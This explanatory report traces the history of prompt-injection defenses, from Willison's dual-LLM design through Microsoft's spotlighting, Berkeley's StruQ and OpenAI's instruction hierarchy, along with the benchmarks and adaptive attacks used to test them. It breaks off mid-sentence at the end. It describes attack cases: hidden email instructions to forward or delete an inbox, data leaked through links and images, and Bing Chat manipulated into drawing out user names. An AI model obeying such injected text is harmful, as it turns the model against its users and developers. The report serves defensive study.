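# Where the Lasting Defenses Against Prompt Injection Came From

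## What prompt injection is and how defenses are judged

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model then acts against the wishes of its user or developer.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarize the latest email in their inbox. The email is from a stranger, and besides an ordinary note about a meeting, it contains a hidden sentence telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to the stranger's address. The assistant can forward mail, so if the model treats that sentence as a command, it will send the stranger everything in the inbox. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses nearly this example. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the independent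 blogger Simon Willison, who named the attack prompt injection in 2022, describes a version in which the email tells the assistant to delete everything.

Attackers now use prompt injection in phishing emails. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described emails that contained a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarizes the inbox (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The hidden text could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

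### One stream of text

A language model only produces text, so it can't forward mail unless a developer wraps ordinary software around it. As Willison explains, the developer usually gives the model a special syntax for requesting a tool. The software scans the model's output for that syntax, runs the tool and pastes the result into the next prompt. Such a request is called a tool call, and a model that can make tool calls is called an agent.

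*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's full loop. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may look up documents and reason about a plan. It then generates a tool call, and the surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the agent's context, the text from which the model works out its next step. In the email case, the stranger's sentence enters the context as part of that result.

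An ordinary program can take different inputs through separate interfaces, but an agent keeps the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email in one context. Although developers put markers between them, nothing forces the model to follow the markers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that this is because the model has no internal distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, a small piece of text. *ASIDE* (2025) notes that an ordinary model also converts a word into the same list of numbers whether it appears in an instruction or a document.

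Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured what the markers do inside a model. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The probes identified the model's reasoning passages as its own reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with markers that labeled the whole conversation as user text. The model's internal record of who was speaking depended on the style of the text and very little on the markers.

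The same pattern appeared in other models, so the evidence doesn't rest on the gardening conversation alone. The pattern is also relevant to real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% when probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% when they measured the most.

### Why the SQL fix does not carry over

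Security engineers have seen this mix-up before, in SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field on a web page, the site pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Parameterized queries prevent this. The developer fixes the structure of the query first, leaving slots for values, and the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value for a slot, so no input can become a command.

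*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups SQL injection with buffer overflows, where an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program, and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's input turns into code on a web page. Engineers contained all three by changing the structure of the system, not by getting better at recognizing malicious input. The paper's table of these attacks also includes prompt injection, and lists its fix as "open". SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from a value, but English has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and developers train models to follow instructions.

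People disagree about how much hope the comparison with SQL injection offers. Wallace and colleagues found it encouraging. Computing solved SQL injection by refusing to treat user input as a privileged instruction, so OpenAI would train models to rank their sources in a similar way. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. In this view, training and marking impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely did. *ASIDE* attempts to build the distinction into the model by rotating the numerical representation of data so that it differs from that of instructions. The resulting models separated the two better, even without dedicated safety training. This is a real step towards what SQL has, but it improves the separation without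 guaranteeing it as a parameterized query does.

David C prefers an older term, the confused deputy, which is a program with broad authority that a less privileged party tricks into misusing it. Willison had applied the term to AI assistants in 2023. For example, a stranger who isn't allowed to read or forward a user's mail can trick an assistant with that permission into doing it for them. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that a designer should assume an attacker who gets text in front of it can use every tool it has.

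### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The email attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in third-party content that the model processes for an innocent user. The attacker can be an ordinary person, such as the job applicant in one of David C's examples who hides a line in a CV for the recruiter's screening software. In a direct prompt injection, the user supplies the instructions, for instance to make a company's translation service do something other than translate, and the attack harms the developer.

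Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user is trying to get past the safety behavior that the maker trained into the model, for example to get help with a phishing email, and there may be no developer's instruction to override. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say a jailbreak violates the model designer's intent, while a prompt injection violates the user's. This test is useful, but it fits direct injection badly, because there the user is the attacker. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection if its text imitates a more trusted source.

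Indirect prompt injection matters most for agents, because the user has done nothing wrong and may never notice the attack. Twenty of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected are about this kind.

### Three families of defense

Some defenses change the prompt or the model, by marking untrusted text or by training the model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Others add a guardrail classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or an attack before or after the main model handles it. The rest enforce rules outside the model, using ordinary software that allows or blocks the agent's actions even if an attack has changed what the model tries to do.

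Researchers have spread their effort fairly evenly across three families of defense. Wang and colleagues gathered 41 defense papers up to October 2025 and sorted them by where the defense steps in. Regrouping them by family gives 11 that change the prompt or the model, 16 that enforce rules outside the model, and 14 that detect attacks, three of them by reading the main model's internal activity.

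### What the tests measure

The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. This measure is easy to game on its own, because an assistant that refuses to open any email has a rate of zero. A test therefore also has to measure how well the agent does its job.

The AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both. It simulates four settings: a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Together they contain 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases (the workspace alone contributes 40 user tasks × 6 attacker goals = 240). After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what happened.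 The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because an injection might fool the judge too.

The benchmark yields three figures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

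The first defenses tested on AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, showed why one figure is not enough to judge a defense. A classifier that aborted the task whenever it detected an injection raised so many false alarms that utility dropped sharply. A simple filter did better by making the agent choose its tools before reading anything untrusted, so that an agent asked only to summarize mail could not send any. This cut attack success to 7.5%. But in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, so the filter cannot prevent it.

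Another weakness of AgentDojo, shared by most benchmarks of this sort, is that the user's request spells out the whole task, so a defense can ignore any instructions the agent finds along the way and lose little. Real users ask for things like "follow the steps in the configuration file". Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks, tested eight defenses on it, and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Researchers still use AgentDojo, often alongside a newer benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, pairs it with AgentDyn, which includes some helpful third-party instructions that the agent should follow.

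Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on what counts as one trial. AgentDojo scores a single attempt, but the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests in which staff made 25 attempts at each of five attacker goals against an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With repeated attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. That average also combined goals of very different severity, such as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. Contest results can be even less precise. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading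 models, and every model was successfully attacked at least once. This shows that none of the 13 had a perfect defense, but the success rate per attempt could still be very low.

The choice of attacks matters more than any of this. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without considering the defense. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defense or probes it, then revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive tests support a claim of robustness. They follow the old security rule of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. Their attacks got past most of the twelve defenses they tried more than 90% of the time.

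AgentDojo can test defenses against a fixed set of attacks or against new ones, which Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add. But Narisetty and colleagues object that most of the headline results for defenses that work outside the model come from fixed sets of attacks, including AgentDojo's.

Even an adaptive test cannot prove that a defense is sound. A successful attack proves a weakness, but an unsuccessful one may mean only that the attacker ran out of time, lacked the skill, or could see the model's replies but not its inner workings.

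### What "durable" can mean

A lasting defense might be one that still holds against adaptive attackers, one that developers still use, or one whose idea later designs still build on, even if nobody runs the original.

A defense can pass one of these tests and fail another. In December 2025 David C still listed marking untrusted text among the ways to make attacks harder, two months after Nasr and colleagues had beaten Microsoft's version of it in over 95% of cases. Willison called his own 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models "pretty bad", and added in 2025 that a Google DeepMind paper had pointed out a potential flaw in it, but the same paper described CaMeL, a more developed system that addressed the flaw. A defense can also withstand attacks but find few users if it is expensive to run. Some of the designs outside the model that Wang and colleagues tested cost up to three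 times as much to run as an undefended agent.

### Who works on defenses

Four kinds of contributor appear repeatedly in this report. Independent writers, such as Willison, publish without the backing of a laboratory or a security firm. University groups work mainly through papers and open code. Large AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, build models or the assistants that run on them, and can deliver a defense directly to their customers. Security vendors sell protection for systems that others have built. Vendors have a reason to promise a lot, and David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Government bodies such as the NCSC and CAISI, which test models and give advice, fit none of these four groups.

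Many authors belong to more than one kind of organization. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition* describes the benchmark as joint work between the startup and ETH Zurich, and three of the AgentDojo paper's six authors list both affiliations. Two independent researchers wrote the role confusion study with a colleague at MIT. *The Attacker Moves Second* has fourteen authors, who come from direct competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as two universities and several smaller organizations.

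## 2022–2023: An independent blogger proposes splitting the assistant in two

The security startup Preamble found prompt injection before the attack had that name, and kept it private. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the attack to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after seeing it work on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. In *5 Years of Defending AI*, Preamble recounts that it first called the attack "command injection" in a patent application. It withheld its exact methods because the attack was so simple and effective.

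The public learned of it in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but it followed an instruction inside the sentence instead. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also writes that Jon Cefalu of Preamble had reported the problem privately in May, before Goodside's posts. On 12 September, the day after Goodside's first post, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", which is still used, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

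Willison was a web developer who, according to the analyst firm RedMonk, co-created Django, a toolkit for building websites. In 2022 he was starting to write software on top of GPT-3. Developers were building products by joining a user's text to a fixed prompt, much as websites vulnerable to SQL injection join it to a database query. He hoped the fix for SQL injection would work here too, with an interface that took instructions and data separately. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already did this and was still vulnerable. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his post saying that this fix looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on current language models.

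The first live case came within days, on 15 September 2022, when Twitter users hijacked a GPT-3 bot belonging to the job site Remoteli.io and made it post ridiculous messages. Hundreds of people tried it before the bot shut down, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### The attack reaches real products

The Remoteli.io bot could only embarrass its owner. By the spring of 2023, developers were connecting language models to email, search and private databases, and Willison (2023) argued in *Prompt injection* that this turned a curiosity into a dangerous vulnerability. Tricking an application does little harm if only the person tricking it sees the output, but an assistant that can forward mail can do much more.

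In February 2023, a group from Saarland University, the CISPA research center and the company sequire technology posted the paper that named indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) pointed out that earlier work assumed a malicious user typing into the model.

The researchers first built a mock assistant that could search, open pages, handle email and store notes. A later revision of the paper adds tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which by then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, so the researchers put instructions in pages on their own machines to avoid exposing anyone else. Bing Chat followed the instructions, trying to draw out the user's real name, giving false summaries of search results and leaving out a named newspaper. It also accepted kinds of instructions from a web page that it normally blocked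 when a user typed them. In the mock email client, the assistant passed an injection on to the user's contacts. Injections against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but were much less effective inside larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates because they thought it too complicated to measure attacks that unfold over a conversation, though they noted that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. The paper is therefore good evidence that a large company had shipped a vulnerable product, but it provides little evidence of how often an attack would work. Its tests also didn't use pages that Bing had found by searching the live web. Willison supplied an anecdote about such a page, in which Bing described the academic Mark Riedl as a time travel expert after Riedl left a hidden note for it on his profile page.

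The group told OpenAI and Microsoft about the problem but had no firm remedy. They saw a dilemma in filtering instructions out of retrieved text. A capable model could follow the instructions it was supposed to remove, while a simpler model might miss encoded instructions.

### The remedies on offer

Developers in this period could warn the model, mark off the untrusted text, try to detect attacks, or ask the user to approve each action. Willison wrote about all four and thought none was good enough.

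**Warnings in the prompt.** One of Goodside's first examples told GPT-3 that the text might contain tricks and that it must keep translating. GPT-3 followed the injected instructions anyway. In a talk the following spring, published as *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript* (2023), Willison called this approach "prompt begging". An attacker can counter any warning with new instructions, and the model may follow either. GPT-4 introduced a separate system prompt, but Willison got past that too after some experimentation.

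**Delimiters** are quotation marks or other symbols placed around the untrusted text. Goodside suggested a version of this in September 2022, and Brian Mastenbrook found an input that defeated it. The idea returned in a 2023 course for developers, taught by Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng in partnership with OpenAI. In *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, Willison (2023) found that the model handled the course's own example well but failed on inputs that Willison wrote. One of those inputs didn't use the delimiters, so stripping them out or choosing random ones would not have stopped it.

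His explanation was that the model receives a single list of integers, in which the delimiters are just more integers. The probes that Ye and colleagues ran in 2026 fit this explanation well. But a few tries in OpenAI's test interface could show that delimiters don't prevent the attack, not whether better marking would make it rarer.

**Detection with more AI** was an early form of the guardrail classifier. Willison's first post on prompt injection included an example from Marco Buono of an input that fooled both the detector and the translator. Willison's general objection was that an attacker can keep trying until something gets through, so a filter that catches 99% of attacks has failed. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) added that no number of tests could prove a prompt safe, and that a developer who upgraded to a new model would have to start testing again,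 because the new model might respond to the same prompt differently.

Willison's 99% was an illustration, and he had not measured any detector. His argument also depends on an attacker who can keep trying. It is a strong argument against the claim that detection solves prompt injection, but a much weaker one against using a filter as one layer among several, since a filter that stops most crude attacks still reduces the number of victims.

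Willison quickly lost confidence in user approval. On 14 April 2023 he recommended that assistants show users an email before sending it, as a simple partial protection. Eleven days later he still called human approval the best defense available, but he expected it to fail in practice because people use assistants to avoid tedium and would learn to click "OK" as fast as they could if asked about everything. He was also nervous about letting software approve low-risk actions automatically, because attackers look for the cases that such a system misjudges. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) later raised the same worry about tired or overloaded people approving unsafe actions.

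### Two models and a controller

With any of these remedies, the same model still reads the stranger's email and operates the tools. In a post on 25 April 2023, Willison proposed giving those jobs to separate models, with ordinary software between them.

The **privileged model** takes requests from the user, decides what to do and can call tools, including ones that send or delete things. It must never read untrusted text.

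The **quarantined model** reads the untrusted text. It has no tools, and the developer should assume it could start acting against the user at any moment.

The **controller** contains no language model. It exchanges messages with the user, runs the tools, starts each model when needed and stores the results under names such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can use those names in its plans but never receives the results themselves.

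Willison traced the request "Summarize my latest email" through the system:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which sees only those words.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and tells the controller to store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it. The privileged model still hasn't seen a word of it.
4. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to run the prompt "Summarize this: `$VAR1`".
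5. The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the text of the email and sends the prompt to the quarantined model. This is the first time either model sees the email.
6. The quarantined model writes a summary. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged model asks the controller to display "Your latest email, summarized: `$VAR2`".
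8. The controller puts the summary in place of `$VAR2` and shows it to the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox. The quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only write text, which the controller stores as `$VAR2` whatever it contains. The privileged model could delete the inbox, but it never reads the instruction. The user might still get a false summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) treats the pattern the same way in a formal model, where an injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer.

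A corrupted answer can still leak data. If the summary contains a link or an image, its web address can carry private information to the attacker's server, and an image sends that information as soon as it is displayed. Willison therefore added that any model that might see untrusted text and private data together must not produce outbound links or images, and may call only services that the developer trusts not to leak. He later coined the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The developer has to build these restrictions into the controller, because splitting the assistant in two does not enforce them.

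### The exception for fixed lists

Willison allowed one kind of output to pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those categories and then pass it on.

For example, a developer might let the quarantined model label an email "invoice", "meeting" or "other". A hostile email could trick it into choosing the wrong label, and the privileged model might then file the email in the wrong place. But the attacker can't pass a new instruction to the privileged model, because the controller rejects anything other than those three words. Ordinary software can do this check easily because it only has to compare the answer with a list, not judge whether a sentence is malicious.

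*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extended this small exception to numbers and true-or-false answers. Its shopping agent, for instance, receives two scores in place of each customer review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is.

### What Willison thought was wrong with it

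Willison was unusually critical of his own proposal. The design treats everything from the user as trusted, so it fails if a stranger persuades the user to copy hostile text and paste it into a request. The quarantined model could also write a summary that persuades the user to copy private data onto an attacker's website, and language models are good at persuasive writing. Willison otherwise distrusted AI detection, but he made room for it here because a detector that only warns about suspicious copying and pasting can be useful even with many false alarms.

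Complexity worried him more. Every new feature gives the developer another chance to let untrusted text through to the privileged model, and one such mistake undoes the protection. Many developers at the time were chaining prompts, feeding one model's output into the next. Text from a stranger's email can carry an attack from each model to the next, so the developer has to keep treating it as dangerous no matter how many models have rewritten it.

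Users would also get a worse assistant. The post opens with a user asking the assistant to add the action items from Julia's latest email to a to-do list. The pattern can handle this because the quarantined model extracts the items and the privileged model adds them to the list, referring to them by a variable name. It can't handle "do whatever Julia asks in her email", because the privileged model would have to read the email to choose which tools to use. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes bugs from a public list of reports, where the privileged model would have to fix the bugs without reading the descriptions of them.

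Willison had called the design "pretty bad". In his talk a week later, he called it "terrible", but said it might be the best anyone could do until somebody found a reliable defense.

The post contained no working system and no measurements of how many ordinary tasks such an assistant could finish or what a second model would add to the cost. It also didn't say whether anyone had tried to break the design. Willison had a good argument that an instruction in an email would never reach the model with the tools, provided the developer made no mistakes. That argument covered less than he thought, given the potential flaw that the CaMeL paper pointed out in 2025. Even so, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included the pattern among six recommended designs that year, credited Willison, and applied it in five of their ten case studies.

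### Older ideas behind the design

Security engineers would have recognized most of this. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1970s paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* had set out the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the powers it needs for its job. The quarantined model applies this principle strictly. It needs no tools to summarize an email, so it gets none.

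A closer ancestor is privilege separation, which Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. OpenSSH needs the highest level of access for a few operations, and a bug anywhere in it could give that access to an attacker. They split it into two processes. One handles all network traffic and has no special privileges. When it needs a sensitive operation, it sends a request to the other process, called the monitor, which checks the request before carrying it out. An attacker who takes over the exposed process is confined to it. Provos and colleagues found that this separation limited the damage from bugs that had let attackers take over whole systems through earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some bugs that nobody knew about when they made the change.

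Willison's post discusses confused deputies but doesn't mention OpenSSH or privilege separation. Jacob and colleagues made that connection in 2025 and called the dual-LLM pattern arguably the simplest version of privilege separation for language models.

The OpenSSH monitor can safely read requests from the exposed process because they come in a fixed format, and it ends the session if it gets one that isn't on its list. A privileged language model has no such protection, and a message from the quarantined model can take it over if it reads the message. Willison therefore had the privileged model work with variable names instead of the quarantined model's text, so it could direct what happens to an email without reading it.

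## 2023–2024: Microsoft marks untrusted text and OpenAI trains models to rank instructions

Willison's design kept the stranger's email away from the model that could use tools. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Microsoft, UC Berkeley and OpenAI instead let one model read both the user's request and the email, and looked for ways to help it tell them apart. Microsoft changed how the email appears in the prompt, while Berkeley and OpenAI retrained the model.

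All three groups relied mainly on fixed sets of attacks and tested models that companies have since replaced. Their success rates show what worked in 2023 and 2024 but can't be used to predict how an assistant would do today.

### The benchmark behind Microsoft's method

Microsoft's method grew out of a December 2023 paper by Yi, Kiciman and colleagues at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. They built a benchmark called BIPIA, which tested models on summarizing articles and answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, with malicious instructions placed at the start, middle or end of the material.

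Yi and colleagues tested 25 models, and every one followed some of the injected instructions. The average attack success rate was 12%, but it was 31% for GPT-4 and 26% for GPT-3.5. On the text tasks, the models that people rated most highly tended to be the easiest to attack. They suggest that this is because more capable models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. The pattern had exceptions, such as WizardLM-70B, which ranked third for ability but followed only 8% of the attacks.

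The researchers thought the attacks worked because the models couldn't tell information from instructions and didn't know not to follow instructions in outside material. For the first problem, the paper proposes **boundary awareness**, which helps the model detect where outside material begins and ends. For the second, it proposes an **explicit reminder** not to follow instructions found there.

A developer who can only send prompts to a model can put the outside material in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's request in the latest turn. With a reminder added, this lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4 from 31% to 21%. Worked examples in the prompt lowered it to 24%, but slightly raised the rate for a smaller model, Vicuna-13B.

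Someone who can retrain the model has better options. Yi and colleagues added two markers to the model's vocabulary to show where outside material begins and ends. They trained the model on prompts that contained attacks, paired with answers that ignored them. When GPT-4 supplied the answers, the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 12% to 0.5% with no loss of general ability. Vicuna-13B became just as resistant, but its score on a test of general conversation fell from 5.2 to 4.6 out of 10. That score fell to 1.7 when the training answers came from the benchmark's answer key instead.

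The test attacks differed in type from the training attacks, which makes the result more convincing. But the same team wrote both sets and did not adapt the attacks to the defense. Yi and colleagues warned developers to test these methods in their own applications before relying on them.

They also removed each remedy in turn. Removing boundary awareness increased attack success more than removing the reminder did, so it made sense to look for a better way to mark the boundary.

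### Spotlighting

Three months later, *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) extended this work. All six authors were at Microsoft, and two, Keegan Hines and Emre Kıcıman, had also worked on BIPIA.

Spotlighting has two steps. Ordinary software changes the untrusted text so that it looks different from the rest of the prompt. The system prompt then explains the change and tells the model never to obey instructions in text that looks like this. The software can change the text in three ways:

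| Method | How the model receives "The meeting moved to Tuesday." |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The meeting moved to Tuesday.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^meeting^moved^to^Tuesday.` |
| Encoding | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgbW92ZWQgdG8gVHVlc2RheS4=` |

Delimiting marks only the beginning and end of the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a symbol between every two words, which marks the text's source throughout. Encoding converts the whole text to a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly. This clearly distinguishes the untrusted text from the developer's English, but it doesn't hide an attack, because the model has to decode the attacker's sentence along with the rest.

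Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. They asked three OpenAI models (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) to summarize the documents or answer questions about them. They counted an attack as successful only if the model replied with nothing but the keyword. If a model summarized the document and mentioned its odd instruction, the attack had failed.

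A warning in the system prompt, without any marking of the untrusted text, made almost no difference to the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Delimiters cut the rate by about half. On the summarization task, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. On question answering, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four ordinary language benchmarks. Encoding reduced them sharply, because the model made mistakes when it decoded the text. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of them. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended datamarking as a minimum, and encoding only for the most capable models.

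They also tried putting a few examples of injections and correct responses in the prompt. This brought GPT-3.5-Turbo's attack success rate below 5%, but they didn't trust the result because the examples resembled the attacks in the test. The model might have learned to resist those attacks and little else. Their main results have a related weakness, because every document carried a variation on the same one-keyword attack. That made scoring easy, but the results are weak evidence of how the defenses would perform against an attacker who wants an agent to forward mail and will try many approaches.

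### What Microsoft warned about

Hines and colleagues included delimiting only for comparison and advised developers not to use it, since anyone who learns the system prompt can copy the delimiters. They assumed that the system prompt would eventually leak. For datamarking, they suggested that the software generate a new random marker for every request. An attacker has a 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters picked from a set of *N*, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20.

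They also suggested inserting the markers at random points, not just at spaces, and avoiding simple ciphers whose output an attacker can predict. These precautions make the marking hard to forge, but the model can still obey an instruction that carries the correct marking.

Hines and colleagues said they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. They drew a comparison with the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals over the same line at different frequencies. Using different frequencies kept ordinary conversation from interfering with the controls, but it didn't stop "phone phreaks", hobbyists who imitated the control tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel that callers couldn't reach.

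Like the older system, spotlighting separates instructions from data well enough to prevent many mistakes, but it isn't secure against someone trying to defeat it. Hines and colleagues wanted a language model with a separate channel for instructions, but saw no straightforward way to build one with current designs.

### Google tries spotlighting on Gemini

Google DeepMind gave spotlighting a harder test in May 2025. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) inserted control tokens throughout the text that Gemini 2.0 retrieved and told the model not to trust instructions in the marked text.

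In their test, a user asks Gemini to summarize a calendar invitation from an attacker. The conversation also contains the user's passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the calendar tool correctly and writes the passport number into the event, where the attacker can read it. The team used three automated methods to produce attacks against an undefended Gemini, then ran those attacks against each defense.

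Spotlighting made only a marginal difference, as did paraphrasing the retrieved text and adding examples of attacks to the prompt. A warning not to reveal private information worked much better, apparently because it came after the retrieved text, just before the model's response.

Spotlighting did poorly here even though these attacks were not tailored to it. It had done very well on the same kind of static test at Microsoft. The models and tasks differed, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Google's attacks were much stronger than Microsoft's requests for a keyword.

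The successful warning forbids the assistant from giving out a passport number, even when the user wants a trusted party to have it. Shi and colleagues also suspected that the warning suited their simple test, where the attacker needed only one tool call, and might do worse against longer attacks.

Google also used the warning to train Gemini 2.5. The team collected attacks that had worked, added the warning so that the model resisted many of them, and trained the new model on the good responses. On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, although attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded considerably more often. Shi and colleagues concluded that training is necessary but should never be the only protection.

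### Berkeley separates instructions from data

A month before Microsoft published spotlighting, Chen, Piet and colleagues at UC Berkeley used the same telephone story to argue for a bigger change. They wrote in *StruQ* (2024) that language models have an unsafe interface because developers have to join instructions and data into a single string. They proposed a "structured query", in which the developer supplies the two separately. Willison had hoped for this interface in 2022.

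StruQ combines an ordinary software front end with a specially trained model. The front end joins the instruction and the data with reserved tokens between them. Willison had objected that delimiters are just more integers in the list the model receives. StruQ's delimiters are integers too, but an attacker can't produce them by typing, because the front end repeatedly deletes any text in the data that would become a delimiter until none is left.

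The model then has to learn what the separator means. Chen and colleagues took an ordinary set of training examples and left at least half unchanged. In the rest, they added a second instruction to the data, but the correct answer still responded only to the developer's instruction. Most of the added instructions were harmless requests from elsewhere in the training set, so the model learned to ignore instructions because they appeared in the data, whether or not they were malicious.

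Chen and colleagues trained StruQ versions of two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Handwritten attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time on the ordinary versions and at most 2% of the time on the StruQ versions. Answer quality hardly changed. On a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of an older model, Llama's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6%, and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%.

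Automated attacks were harder to stop. When another language model wrote the injections, StruQ cut their success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. The strongest attack chose its text using the target model's internal calculations, and it still succeeded more than half the time against both models. Few real attackers have such access to a commercial model, so this result is closer to a worst case than to a prediction of real attacks. Chen and colleagues said that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

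Some of the same researchers later developed SecAlign. StruQ trains the model only on the right response to each attacked prompt, while SecAlign adds a wrong response that follows the injection and trains the model to prefer the right one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) cites SecAlign's finding that this made the log-probability gap between the two responses 2.8 times as large as training on right responses alone did.

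### OpenAI ranks the sources

A chatbot's developer, who writes its system prompt, and its user may both have good reasons to give it instructions, so a rule to ignore every instruction in the data is too simple. In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed that the model should rank the sources of its instructions and follow the higher-ranked one when they conflict.

The developer's system prompt has the highest privilege, followed by the user's messages and then the model's own earlier outputs. Results from tools, including web pages and emails, have the lowest. Wallace and colleagues compared this ranking to an operating system, which lets some programs do things that others can't. They wrote that existing language models treated every instruction as if it came from the most trusted part of the system.

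The ranking matters only when instructions conflict, so the model also has to recognize a conflict. Suppose a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars. A user's request that it speak Spanish is **aligned**, and the chatbot should follow it because it fits the developer's purpose. An instruction to sell a car for $1 is **misaligned**. The chatbot should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can continue without following it, and otherwise refuse.

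OpenAI generated different training examples for the two cases:

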